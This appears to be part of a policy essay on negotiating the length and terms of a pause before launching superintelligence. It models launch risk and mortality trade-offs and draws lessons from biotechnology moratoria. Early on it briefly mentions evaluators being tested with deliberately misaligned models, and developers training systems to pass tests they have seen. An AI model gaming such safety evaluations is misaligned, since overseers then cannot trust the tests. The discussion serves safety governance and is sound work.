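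A longtermist gains from every year of delay until the 29th, so she has a motive to hold up approval long after the risk falls below the agreed limit. Her allies could demand tests that no system could pass, dispute every good result, or oppose funding for better tests. If developers bear the burden of proof, uncertainty alone keeps the pause in place.

The parties could make cheating harder by fixing the tests and the limit before either side knows the results, and by giving the decision to a body that neither side can overrule or dismiss. Each side could also test the evaluators by secretly submitting models that researchers have deliberately misaligned, like those Anthropic plans to use to check its own methods. Both sides would then learn how often the evaluators miss a dangerous system. If the evaluators missed half of these models, they should not certify that the risk of a launch is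 below 6.5%.

Publishing the evidence, as Cotra recommends, would let both sides challenge a bad decision. But some details of the tests would have to stay secret, because developers could train a system to pass any test they had seen in full. So even with a carefully written rule, both sides would have to trust the evaluators to some extent.

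## What besides speed could be traded for delay?

So far the two sides have bargained only over when to launch and on what evidence. If someone is ready to launch today at 20% risk, these terms leave little room for a deal, because people alive today would refuse to wait more than 1.4 years. A longtermist who wants a longer delay has to offer them something other than speed.

### Trading across issues

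Suppose a longtermist and a representative of people alive today have to settle both how long to wait and how much to spend on medical research. The longtermist gives the wait 8 out of 10 points for importance and the budget 2, while the representative gives them 4 and 6. If they compromise halfway on each issue, each side gets 5 points. If the longtermist decides the wait and the representative decides the budget, the longtermist gets 8 points and the representative gets 6.

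Both sides gain because each gives up what it values less. The trade would still work if the longtermist cared far more than her opponent about both issues, since all that matters is how much each side values one issue relative to the other. But the parties have to settle both issues together, as with Jenny's two choices, because once the longtermist had secured her delay, she would have less reason to pay for medicine.

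*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as "trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". In the main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. Paul agrees to stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice for something they consider much more important. Ord also considers a single opportunity where no available option is better for both sides than no deal. Adding a side payment can then make an agreement possible, and both sides will usually prefer this to tossing a coin.

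Many people seem willing to make such trades. *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (Pelc 2025) surveyed 4,300 Americans before the 2024 election about deals between political opponents. In one, a Democrat and a Republican would each give to a neutral charity instead of their own party. Large majorities were open to the idea, though people with stronger views were less open. Respondents' main practical worry was that the other side wouldn't keep its word, followed by discomfort at treating beliefs as things to trade. Both concerns would probably be greater if the trade involved years of life.

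### What longer lives would buy

The most valuable thing a longtermist could offer is a lower risk of death during the wait. Suppose medicine without superintelligence halved background mortality in the running example, from 2.5% a year to 1.25%. The optimal delay for people alive today would then be

t* = (1/0.1054) ln[0.2 × (0.0125 + 0.1054)/(0.0125 − 0.0007)] ≈ 6.6 years,

instead of 0.7. They would launch at a risk of 10%, not 18.6%.

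The table also shows the effect of smaller falls in mortality. It assumes that the fall happens at once and that, without a deal, someone launches today at 20% risk. The last column gives the Nash result with equal weights.

| Fall in mortality | Best delay for people alive today | Longest delay they would accept | Agreed delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 years | 1.4 years | 0.9 years |
| 10% | 1.5 years | 3.2 years | 2.0 years |
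| 25% | 3.0 years | 6.6 years | 4.1 years |
| 50% | 6.6 years | 15.8 years | 8.7 years |

Halving mortality makes the agreed delay almost ten times as long and raises humanity's chance of survival under the deal from 82% to 91%. It also raises the expected remaining life of people alive today from 1,121 years to 1,164. At the world's actual death rate of about 0.8% a year, halving mortality would lengthen the delay that is best for them from 11 years to 18.

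Bostrom models a much sharper fall, in which mortality drops to 1/1,400 a year as soon as a capable system exists. The best pauses become longer, but not dramatically, because most of the safety gains in his model come early and a discount rate of 3% matters much more than a death rate of 0.07%. At a discount rate of 1.5%, the pauses lengthen more, especially if the system starts out very dangerous. Bostrom also assumes that life improves after the launch. With neither that improvement nor any discounting, launching would never be the best choice under the running example's formula, because it would only expose people alive today to risk.

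Bostrom points out that a foreseeable medical advance can justify delay even before it arrives. If people were confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching. Their risk of dying during that wait would be no greater than over ten years at current death rates. In the running example, a 90% fall in mortality five years from now would justify a wait of about 24 years.

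A mere halving would have to come sooner, within about three years. Otherwise, people alive today should ignore it and launch after eight months. Bostrom's results show how much such medical advances would be worth, but he does not estimate how likely they are.

### Exempting medical AI

Longtermists could agree to exempt medical AI and other narrow systems from a pause. One reader, commenting on *The costs of caution*, an online essay about slowing AI, argues that caution about large language models need not delay technologies built differently, such as self-driving vehicles. Longtermists would give up little by agreeing to the exemption if the same is true of medicine.

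The best evidence so far comes from rentosertib, a drug for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. Insilico Medicine used generative AI to design the molecule and AI to identify the protein it acts on. In 2025, *Nature Medicine* published the results of a placebo-controlled phase 2a trial in patients. A trial this early cannot establish how well a drug works in general use. According to the trial report, few drugs discovered by AI had reached human trials at all. Shimabukuro (2026), in an article written with ChatGPT's help, finds that most medical uses of AI still support human work, for instance in trial design and safety assessment. Such support can speed up research, but it is far from enough to halve the world's death rate.

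People disagree about whether narrow systems could do much more. Dario Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. But the powerful AI he predicts, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", is the kind of general system that a pause would hold back. Emilia Javorsky, who trained as a doctor and works on AI policy, objects in the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* that people repeat, without examining it, the claim that curing cancer requires superintelligence. If she is right to doubt it, an exemption for narrow systems could give people alive today much of what they want from a launch, but the exemption is worth far less to them if the cures need general AI.

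An exemption could also let dangerous systems through. Another reader of *The costs of caution* warns that an AI as good with viral genomes as GPT-4 was with language would threaten civilisation. Such a system could still be narrow and useful to doctors. Developers could also describe a general model as medical to escape the pause.

The exemption would therefore be safer if it depended on what a system can do rather than on its stated purpose. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that outside experts test every model above a certain computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. An exempt medical system could face the same tests, with a lower threshold for models trained on biological data.

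People alive today have more reason than longtermists to insist on this. Suppose an exemption halved mortality and led to the 8.7-year delay. If the exemption had more than about a 4% chance of causing human extinction at the outset, people alive today would be better off with an immediate launch at 20% risk. A longtermist could tolerate an extinction risk from the exemption of up to about 12%.

### Medical research and faster approval

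A longtermist could also pay for research on ageing and neglected diseases. Money for neglected diseases can save lives soon, but not enough of them to change the timing much. At Thornley's figure of $4,500 for each child saved from malaria, saving another 600,000 people a year would cost $2.7 billion a year. That would reduce the world's deaths by about 1% and lengthen the best delay in the running example by only a month. The programme might still be well worth funding because the children saved would gain so much.

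Ageing research has the opposite problem. Most deaths today are from age-related illness, so success could lower mortality enough to justify a long delay. But the longtermist can only promise to fund the work, because nobody can guarantee success by a particular date.

Slow approval makes this harder. Amodei says a drug usually takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European regulatory process. In the running example, a treatment entering that process today would arrive too late to justify waiting, even if it halved mortality. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI predictions of toxicity, smaller dose ranges in trials, and comparison groups simulated from existing data. Because an ageing trial that waited for deaths could take decades, he also suggests developing measures that show earlier whether a treatment works.

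Longtermists would give up little by supporting faster drug approval, because it does not require more capable AI. Amodei thinks it might also help with defence against biological attacks. However, regulators might approve more useless or harmful drugs, and people alive today would have to weigh that risk against the time saved. Faster approval also achieves little unless there are good drugs to approve.

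### Preservation, money and priority

Brain preservation aims to keep a dead person's brain intact until future medicine can revive them. Cryonics does this by storing the body or head at very low temperatures. Unlike the other concessions, preservation could help people who die before the launch. If everyone who died during the wait had a 10% chance of revival after a successful launch, the best delay in the running example would rise to about 1.5 years. A 50% chance would raise it to 7.4 years.

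Nobody has revived a preserved person, so any estimate of the chance of revival is a guess. Preserving all of the 62 million people who die each year would also require an enormous new industry. Many people would refuse preservation, and others would die in ways that destroy the brain. Offering to pay for anyone who wants it would be reasonable, but it would be wrong to treat that offer as equivalent to a cure.

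Sharing the wealth that AI creates is a more familiar proposal. Amodei suggests income support funded by taxes on AI companies or capital gains, and investment accounts for everyone. A promise to share wealth after the launch can't compensate people for waiting, because it makes an early launch more attractive. Payments during the wait make waiting better, but the gain is small compared with centuries of extra life. Without discounting, doubling the quality of life before the launch would lengthen the best delay only from eight months to just under a year. Amodei also expects rapid growth to fund the payments, and a long pause might prevent that growth.

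Sharing is better justified as a condition of any launch. One reader of *The costs of caution* asked why the corporations that owned advanced AI would care for the poor and sick. Guaranteed access to the cures would answer that doubt.

The old and the ill have the most to lose from delay, so they could get new treatments first. Priority alone would rarely make up for the delay. For a person with about 10 years left, medicine would have to cut the yearly risk of death from 10% to about 2% for a four-year wait to be as good as launching today. If treatments were scarce, giving the old priority would also leave fewer for younger patients, and supporters of fair innings would object to that.

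### What longtermists could get for speed

Longtermists can also accept an earlier launch in return for measures that make the future safer. Safety spending is the best of these because both sides benefit. Suppose more money made launch risk fall by 20% a year instead of 10%. People alive today would then choose to wait 3.2 years and launch at a risk of 9.8%. Their expected remaining life would rise from 1,121 years to 1,169, and humanity's chance of survival from 81% to 90%. Longtermists' preferred delay would fall from 29 years to 17. But money may not buy progress on the hardest problems, and developers can label ordinary product work as safety research.

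Better security requires less sacrifice than a long delay. Amodei proposes strong protection for model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and regular tests of whether companies' systems can be broken into. A rival that stole the weights could launch the model without the precautions the bargain required. But good security does nothing about a system its owners failed to align, and it may help a small group keep control of a very powerful technology.

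The ability to halt AI development would let longtermists accept speed now without giving up the chance to stop later. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls this "capability restraint" and treats it as one of three things that safe development depends on, along with safety progress and the ability to evaluate risk. The ability is worth little in a bargain unless it exists before anyone needs it. Governments would need legal authority, ways to monitor large computing centres and practice in stopping work. Supporters of speed would rightly worry that a government with this ability might use it too readily.

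Some proposed restraints are much weaker than a halt. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a pause but suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to develop its successors. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. In the running example, a delay of two to five months would lower launch risk by only 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points, so a longtermist should ask for more than that in return for giving up years of waiting.

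She could also ask that nobody make irreversible decisions for, say, 50 years after the launch. During that time, people could use superintelligence to cure diseases but not to settle other star systems, fix a permanent constitution or hand over control of the world. People alive today would still get the cures. The arithmetic in *Astronomical Waste* implies that postponing a billion-year future by 50 years is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a good future by five millionths of a percentage point.

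This exchange is attractive in theory, because the restriction requires both sides to give up so little. But it would not reduce the risk of extinction at the launch, which is itself irreversible. It would also be hard to enforce, because whoever controlled the superintelligence might be strong enough to ignore the promise.

### When the benefits don't arrive

Ord distinguishes two kinds of trust needed for moral trade. Each side must trust that the other will do what it promised, and that it would not have done so anyway. The second is a serious problem here. If a government was already going to fund ageing research or permit medical AI, longtermists would be offering people alive today nothing new in return for delay.

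Promises of medical progress are also risky because the people who wait are certain to bear the delay but may never get the progress. If they agree to the 8.7-year delay and mortality does not fall, their expected remaining life would be 1,044 years, compared with 1,120 if they had launched today. They should accept only if the medicine has at least a 64% chance of working.

A right to leave would make the offer much better. If people could tell within two years that mortality was not going to fall, and could then launch, failure would reduce their expected remaining life by only two years. A 5% chance of success would then be enough. The longtermist might get only a two-year delay, but that would still raise humanity's chance of survival from 80% to 84%.

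Ord also suggests that the parties put money into escrow and forfeit it if they break their promises. Longtermists could deposit the medical budget before the pause began, which would protect against their refusing to pay but not against the research failing. Promises that extend over decades are even harder to keep, because the people who made them may no longer be in charge.

Paying developers to hold back can also create bad incentives. Ord gives the example of someone who starts eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. A company might similarly prepare a reckless launch to get a better offer, so it is safer to pay for medicine that benefits everyone.

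The hardest objection is that nothing compensates a person who dies during the delay. Even with mortality halved, about one in ten people alive today would die during the 8.7-year wait in the running example. The bargain still lowers the average person's risk of dying before or during the launch from 20% to 17.5%, so they could reasonably agree to it in advance.

People with 10 years left would lose from the wait even if medicine halved their mortality as well, because their expected remaining life would fall from 1,120 years to 841. A bargain can therefore benefit people alive today as a group and still sacrifice some of them. Early treatment and the offer of preservation would reduce that sacrifice, but those who died waiting would not benefit from the added safety.

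## Would the agreement last as generations change?

In the running example, the pause lasts 10.6 years, and 23% of the people alive at the start would die before the launch and be replaced by newborns. Politicians and officials would change too, and their successors might not want to keep the bargain.

A plan is time-inconsistent if people choose it today and reject it later, although nothing unexpected has happened. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz explains how this can happen to a fully informed person. He imagines looking forward to champagne on 26 September. If the date matters because it is his birthday, its importance stays the same as it approaches. If it matters more only because it is getting closer, his priorities will shift and he may abandon his earlier plans. Strotz proves that people avoid this only if they discount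 the future at a constant rate. The importance of 1958 relative to 1957 is then the same in 1957 as it was in 1956.

Bostrom's timing models use constant discount rates, so they don't have this problem. But in a footnote he describes two ways a real pause could last forever without anyone wanting it to.

### Why every launch date looks too soon

People discount the near future much more steeply than the distant future. Bostrom calculates that a swimmer who hesitates to get into cold water behaves like someone with a discount rate of about 50% a minute.

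A far weaker preference could delay a launch for decades. Suppose people regard a death on any later day as 1% less bad than a death today. They give all future dates the same weight, so they can still plan to launch after eight months. When that day comes, launching carries an 18.6% risk of dying at once. Launching tomorrow carries almost the same risk, but they treat it as 18.4%, so they wait a day. If they made this choice afresh each morning, they would keep waiting until the risk fell below 0.7%, which takes about 32 years, longer than even the longtermist would wait.

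Steep discounting can also end a pause too early. Strotz was mainly interested in spendthrifts, who keep putting off saving. If a launch would bring profits this year and any loss of control would come later, impatient companies and governments would have a reason to hurry.

Strotz describes two ways to deal with the problem. People can bind themselves in advance, as savers do when they join schemes that pay little interest but make it hard to withdraw money. Or they can choose the best plan among those they will actually follow. Officials who knew that missing the eight-month date would mean waiting 32 years should launch on time, because more than half the people alive today would die during the wait.

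He also trusted people to make binding decisions about their own future as long as those decisions did not take effect for a couple of years. That is a good reason to agree on the conditions for a launch well before anyone has a system ready.

### When turnover matters

Under Bostrom's other mechanism, the launch could keep being postponed even if no one is inconsistent. If the people with influence over the launch are never very old or very sick, they may prefer to wait for decades. By then a new group of similar age will have replaced them, with its own reasons to wait.

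Generational turnover alone doesn't change how much launch risk either side should accept. If mortality is constant and newborns replace the dead, the highest risk that living people should accept in the running example stays at about 19%, and the longtermist's limit stays at 0.9%.

Ageing does make a difference. With the realistic death rates used earlier, a 40-year-old should accept a launch risk of 1.9%, rising to 4.4% at 50 and 9% at 60. If today's 40-year-olds wrote 1.9% into a treaty, the pause would last 22 years, but they would want to end it after about 12 and a half. They could avoid this by allowing for their ageing when they wrote the rule.

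Losing control is harder for them to allow for. If whoever is 40 at the time always decides, nobody in charge will ever accept more than 1.9%. The table compares the delay each age group would plan for itself with the delay that would result if people of that age always decided.

| Age of those in control | Delay they would plan today | Delay if people of that age always decide |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 years | No launch |
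| 30 | 17 years | 33 years |
| 40 | 12.5 years | 22 years |
| 60 | 4.7 years | 7.6 years |

Bostrom's worry is therefore justified if young adults always decide. If 20-year-olds were always in charge, they would never launch, because in the model a launch would not lower their risk of dying until they were older. But national leaders are more often close to 60, and at that age the effect adds only about three years.

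Strotz anticipated this problem with a story about brothers who share an estate. The oldest living brother controls the income, and each year he dies and the next oldest takes over. The brother in charge can set up a trust that the others cannot undo, or he can favour the people he prefers while he has control. Launching early would be like the second choice. Today's 20-year-olds could expect 1,120 more years of life from an immediate launch at 20% risk, but only 59 if their successors never launched. Even people who want a long pause might therefore launch at once, for fear that the pause would become permanent.

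Medical progress can also change the plan. Suppose the parties agree on a 4.1-year pause, and three years into it a new treatment unexpectedly halves mortality. The highest launch risk that people alive then should accept falls from about 19% to 10%. Launching on schedule would carry a 13% risk, so they should wait until 6.6 years after the pause began. Extending the pause is a sensible response to new information, not time inconsistency, but a series of such extensions could add up to a very long pause.

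### Does the bargain bind people born later?

A child born in the fifth year of the pause did not exist when the parties agreed to it. Under presentism, which counts only people who exist now, her interests did not count then but count fully once she is born. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, describes the more usual approach of ranking whole histories of the world, from the remote past to the remote future. Such a ranking does not change when somebody is born.

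This makes presentism time-inconsistent, even if every individual is patient and rational. Suppose births keep the world's death rate at 0.8% a year, but the rate among people alive today rises to 1% in about nine years. A presentist who plans today should plan to launch then, when launch risk will be 8%. But a presentist who decides nine years from now will also count the children born since. They are less likely to die soon, so she should wait about two more years, until the risk is 6.4%.

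A necessitarian, who counts everyone whose existence does not depend on the choice, can include some of these children from the start. This reduces the inconsistency but does not show that the children have agreed to anything.

The economist Partha Dasgupta considers contracts of little use in deciding how many people there should be. In *Population, consumption and resources* (1997), he argues that potential people, unlike future people, cannot be parties to a contract. People who will exist however long an AI pause lasts could at least have representatives, but people whose existence depends on its length could not.

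Thomas Jefferson and James Madison debated a similar question. In a September 1789 letter to Madison, Jefferson argued that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that the living may use it but cannot commit it to their own purposes after they die. He calculated from French mortality tables that half the adults alive at any time would be dead within 18 years and eight months, and concluded that every law and public debt should expire after 19 years.

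In the running example, the equivalent period is 28 years, by which time half the people alive today would have died. A 10.6-year pause falls well within that limit, while the longtermist's 29-year pause slightly exceeds it. Governments have not adopted Jefferson's rule for debt, and Bostrom remarks that they often fund current consumption by leaving vast debts to future generations.

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison replied that some debts benefit the people who inherit them, such as those taken on to repel an invasion. He thought the living could owe something for what earlier generations had done for them, as long as the burden was no greater than the benefit. He also argued that people tacitly accept existing laws unless they object, since otherwise every newcomer would have to consent to majority rule itself.

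By Madison's standard, the child born in the fifth year has benefited so far. Launch risk has fallen from 20% to 11.8%, and she owes that reduction to the people who died waiting. But with constant mortality, she could expect 1,235 more years of life if the launch happened now and only 1,143 if it happened on the agreed date. What she owes them does not by itself give her a reason to wait longer.

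The stronger reason to keep the bargain is that others may have relied on it. If longtermists paid for medical research in return for 10.6 years of delay, ending the pause after five would let everyone else keep the medicine without providing the full delay they had promised. A government that keeps such benefits should normally keep the promise too, even if many of its citizens were born after it was made. It would have less reason to do so if the promised medicine had failed, or if nobody had a way to end the pause.

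The living also have a power over later generations that those generations can never have over them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* points out. A launch uses that power more completely than a pause does, because later generations can end a pause but cannot undo a failed launch. But a pause is just as irreversible for people who die before it ends.

### Ways to bind successors

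Many writers have compared constitutions to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could not follow the Sirens. *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), by the political theorist Jon Elster, quotes an early version from Spinoza, who observed that kings tell their judges to disobey any royal command that breaks established law.

The comparison is imperfect because Ulysses bound himself, while governments often bind their opponents and successors. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks how government by consent can be compatible with rules that pre-empt later consent. The answer depends partly on how hard the rules are to change. The usual ways of binding successors protect against different dangers.

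| Device | Reduces the risk of early collapse? | Reduces the risk of permanent extension? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry date | No | Yes |
| Automatic renewal unless legislators object | Yes | No |
| Supermajority needed to end the pause early | Yes | No |
| Supermajority needed to extend it | No | Yes |
| Independent agency | Yes, by resisting political pressure | Only with narrow powers |
| Treaty with an exit clause | Only through a notice period | Yes |

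Jefferson preferred laws that expire to laws that last until repealed, because factions, bribery and private interests can block a repeal that most people want. Madison replied that a deadline produces its own factions and might leave no law in force. If a pause on AI expired with no rules to replace it, developers could race to launch without regulation. The parties should therefore agree at the start on the safety rules that will apply after the pause ends.

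Frequent renewal votes make a pause more likely to end early. If a ten-year pause needed nine yearly votes, each with a 90% chance of success, it would have a 39% chance of lasting the full term. A single vote halfway through would give it a 90% chance. Automatic renewal avoids this problem but can keep a pause in place for too long. If legislators had a 10% chance each year of ending a pause that should already be over, it would last ten extra years on average. Ten more years after a 10.6-year pause would reduce the expected remaining life of people alive at that point from 1,308 years to 1,074.

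Supermajority rules can protect both sides. The agreement could require two-thirds of the votes to end the pause before the agreed date, and also two-thirds to extend it past that date. A minority of just over a third could then block an early end to the pause but could not extend it.

An independent agency would be less exposed to elections and lobbying. But its officials would have a reason to keep waiting, because the public would blame them far more readily for a disastrous launch than for deaths during a delay. Bostrom is most worried about procrastination when one dominant actor, or an international body with "broad discretion over timing", controls the launch. Such a body should apply a limit that the parties have already set, instead of choosing its own date.

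Exit clauses make a treaty less likely to become permanent but easier to break. If each member has a 2% chance of leaving every year, the chance that none leaves within ten years is 67% for a treaty with two members and 13% for one with ten. A small country's departure might not matter, but either of the two leading AI powers could end the pause by leaving. A long notice period would give the other members time to respond.

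### Collapse or a permanent ban?

Bostrom fears a permanent ban, but he thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement because somebody would eventually launch advanced AI. The same competition could also end a pause long before it had achieved its purpose. Stricter enforcement would therefore make an agreement less likely to collapse but more likely to become permanent.

Progress in safety can itself make the agreement more likely to collapse. Suppose a race always increases the risk of a launch by half, so that today it would raise the risk from 20% to 30%. At the start, people alive today do better with a 10.6-year pause (1,013 years of expected life) than with a race (980). After five years, the risk with a race would be only 17.7%. People alive then could expect 1,152 years of life if they raced, compared with 1,143 if they kept to the agreement.

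They would prefer the race from a little over two years into the pause until about the seventh year. Leaving would never gain them more than ten years of expected life, so a modest penalty could remove the incentive. A ten-year pause would barely avoid the problem, and the 4.1-year pause avoids it easily. With a 12-year pause, leaving after five years would gain them about 37 years of expected life.

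The two sides have different reasons to fear a failed agreement. The table shows what each could expect at the start.

| What happens | Expected remaining life of people alive today | Humanity's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Race today | 980 years | 70% |
| Pause collapses into a race after five years | 1,021 years | 82% |
| Pause ends after 10.6 years as agreed | 1,013 years | 92% |
| Pause never ends | 40 years | 0% |

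If the agreement collapses early, this mainly hurts longtermists, while people alive today do slightly better than if everyone had kept it. If the pause never ends, both sides lose almost everything, but people alive today should be less willing to risk this because they gain less from the agreement.

A pause that collapses is better for both sides than no pause only if the safety gains last after the collapse. If developers had stockpiled chips and the later race still carried a 30% risk, people alive today could expect only 870 years of life, and humanity's chance of survival would be no better than with a race today. Longtermists therefore have good reason to ask for a rule that ending the pause early requires a supermajority, and for limits on building up computing power during the pause. A representative of people alive today can accept both, as long as no agency can postpone the end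 date on its own.

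## What do temporary moratoria in biotechnology show?

Since 1974, biologists and governments have several times paused research they thought might be dangerous. Most of these pauses had an expected length and a condition for ending, so they offer some evidence of how a bargain over AI might work.

| Pause | Who imposed it | Planned length | Actual length | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, July 1974 | Leading researchers | Until a meeting in early 1975 | 7 months | Research under containment rules |
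| Recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts, July 1976 | City council | 3 months | 7 months | A city ordinance |
| Transmissible H5N1 flu, January 2012 | Flu researchers | 60 days | 12 months | Research in countries that approved it |
| US gain-of-function funding, October 2014 | Federal government | Under a year | 38 months | Case-by-case review |
| US gain-of-function funding, May 2025 | Federal government | About 4 months | More than 16 months | A ban on funding some of the research |

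### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. The usual host was *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and some biologists feared that this "recombinant" DNA could spread disease. On 26 July 1974, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One type could give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the other copied DNA from animal viruses. They set no end date, but wanted the deferral to last until researchers had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them. They also asked for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that the danger was only potential and that some worthwhile experiments would have to wait.

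Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported in the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that participants agreed most of the work should resume, with safeguards that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. The safeguards would be strictest at first and change as people learned more. A few experiments remained off limits, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

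The participants also realised that they could engineer bacteria that would barely survive outside a laboratory, and they expected this to make the work safer by many orders of magnitude. Federal rules later required such strains for some experiments, with about one bacterium in 100 million expected to survive outside the laboratory.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, announced those rules on 23 June 1976, effective that day (NIH, 1976). They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, but the Congressional Research Service (1982) notes that they originally bound only research that NIH supported.

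Two weeks later, the city council of Cambridge, home to Harvard and MIT, voted 5–4 to impose its own three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments and to set up a review board made up mainly of ordinary residents, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. Strike's *Council Extends DNA Experiment Ban* reports that the council then extended the moratorium by three months, as the board and the scientists had already agreed.

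On 7 February 1977, the council voted 9–0 for the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). The ordinance allowed most of the research under the NIH rules and some local ones, banned the most hazardous class of experiment and set a fine of $200 a day for violations. The Economist's *One city's concern* describes the final debate as angry, but a council that had split almost evenly over the pause agreed unanimously on the rules that replaced it. This is an encouraging sign that a pause can give opponents time to reach a settlement.

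### Bird flu

The next pause began after two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between ferrets. On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to work that might make the virus spread more easily among mammals. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* reports that Fouchier acknowledged a concern that a government might otherwise stop the research. The researchers were comparing a pause with what might happen without one, as parties to a bargain do.

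In February, a meeting at the World Health Organization recommended that the halt continue until the relevant authorities had settled the safety conditions for further work. The researchers agreed, so the end of the halt now depended on a decision by those authorities instead of a fixed date. By October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka were arguing in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* (2012) that it was unreasonable to wait for every country to decide.

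The researchers ended the halt on 23 January 2013, after 369 days. In *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* (2013), Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues told scientists to restart only where their governments had approved the work, which excluded research in the United States or with US funding. Fouchier said in WFDD's *Scientists Put An End To Moratorium On Bird Flu Research* that an American decision might take another one, two or three years, and asked, "So, how long do you want us to wait?"

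CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) quotes the molecular biologist Richard Ebright, who called the restart "premature and irresponsible" because nobody had independently assessed the risks and benefits. An editorial in *Nature* agreed that such an assessment was lacking, but said the halt had led to closer scrutiny of the claimed benefits. The researchers had called the halt mainly to explain their work and let governments review their policies. It did not produce a new safety method comparable to the weakened bacteria of the 1970s. Both teams published their full results during the halt, so it delayed further experiments but did not keep the existing findings secret.

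### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research makes a pathogen more dangerous, for example by helping it spread. The dispute over it returned 21 months after the bird flu halt ended. On 17 October 2014, the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It allowed exceptions for urgent research and asked other researchers to pause voluntarily. Advisers would have six months to make recommendations, and officials would have three more to write a policy.

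The US pause on funding gain-of-function research lasted more than three years. In January 2017, federal departments received guidance on how to review such research. The health department adopted a review process on 19 December, the day NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause. The pause outlasted the administration that imposed it because it continued by default until officials finished the replacement policy.

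The government later wrote a broader oversight policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Trump signed the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which gave officials 120 days to revise or replace that policy and required them to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research at least until they had done so.

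The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), appeared 441 days after the order. The suspension continued even then because agencies had another 180 days to publish their own guidance. The policy permanently bans federal funding for some research and sends less clear cases to an independent review body. Scientists must immediately stop any work that may fall under the ban and report it within 24 hours. Those who fail to recognise and report such work can lose federal funding for up to five years.

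These terms are stricter than AI companies' if-then commitments because the funder can penalise anyone who ignores them. But what triggers them can still be unclear. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter controls, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict in practice, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*, 2026).

### Children with edited genes

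Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos, and any resulting children can pass the change on to their own. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to create children this way until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed on the use. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins. Foong reports in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2025) that China changed its law, that He spent three years in jail, and that he has since returned to gene-editing research.

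Four months after He's announcement, Lander, Baylis and colleagues proposed a more formal agreement in *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*. Paul Berg, who had led the 1974 appeal, was one of the 18 authors. Countries would promise to allow no births from edited embryos for a fixed period. Genetic Literacy Project's *Top CRISPR researchers want global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019) quotes the suggestion that five years "might be appropriate". After that, a country could approve a particular use if it gave public notice, joined an international consultation, evaluated the case openly and found broad support among its people. Laboratory research and treatments that made no heritable changes would continue.

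This plan combines a bounded pause with a conditional one, much like the AI agreements considered earlier. Governments did not adopt it, and a five-year pause would have ended in 2024. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (May 2025) records a new appeal by three organisations, which had no legal force either. Smith and Hunt's *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (August 2026) argued for waiting at least another ten years.

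The proposed end date has therefore moved from 2024 to 2035 and then to 2036 or later. That resembles Bostrom's hesitant swimmer, but there are also scientific reasons to wait. In June 2026, Chemical & Engineering News reported that a newer editing method fixed some mutations in human embryos but created others.

BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans* quotes critics who doubted that the 2019 proposal would have stopped He Jiankui, because he worked in secret and against a clear scientific consensus. This is a fair criticism of a voluntary promise, though his prison sentence may have discouraged others. Futurism's *Gene Editing Ban* notes that about 30 countries already had laws that directly or indirectly barred heritable genome editing.

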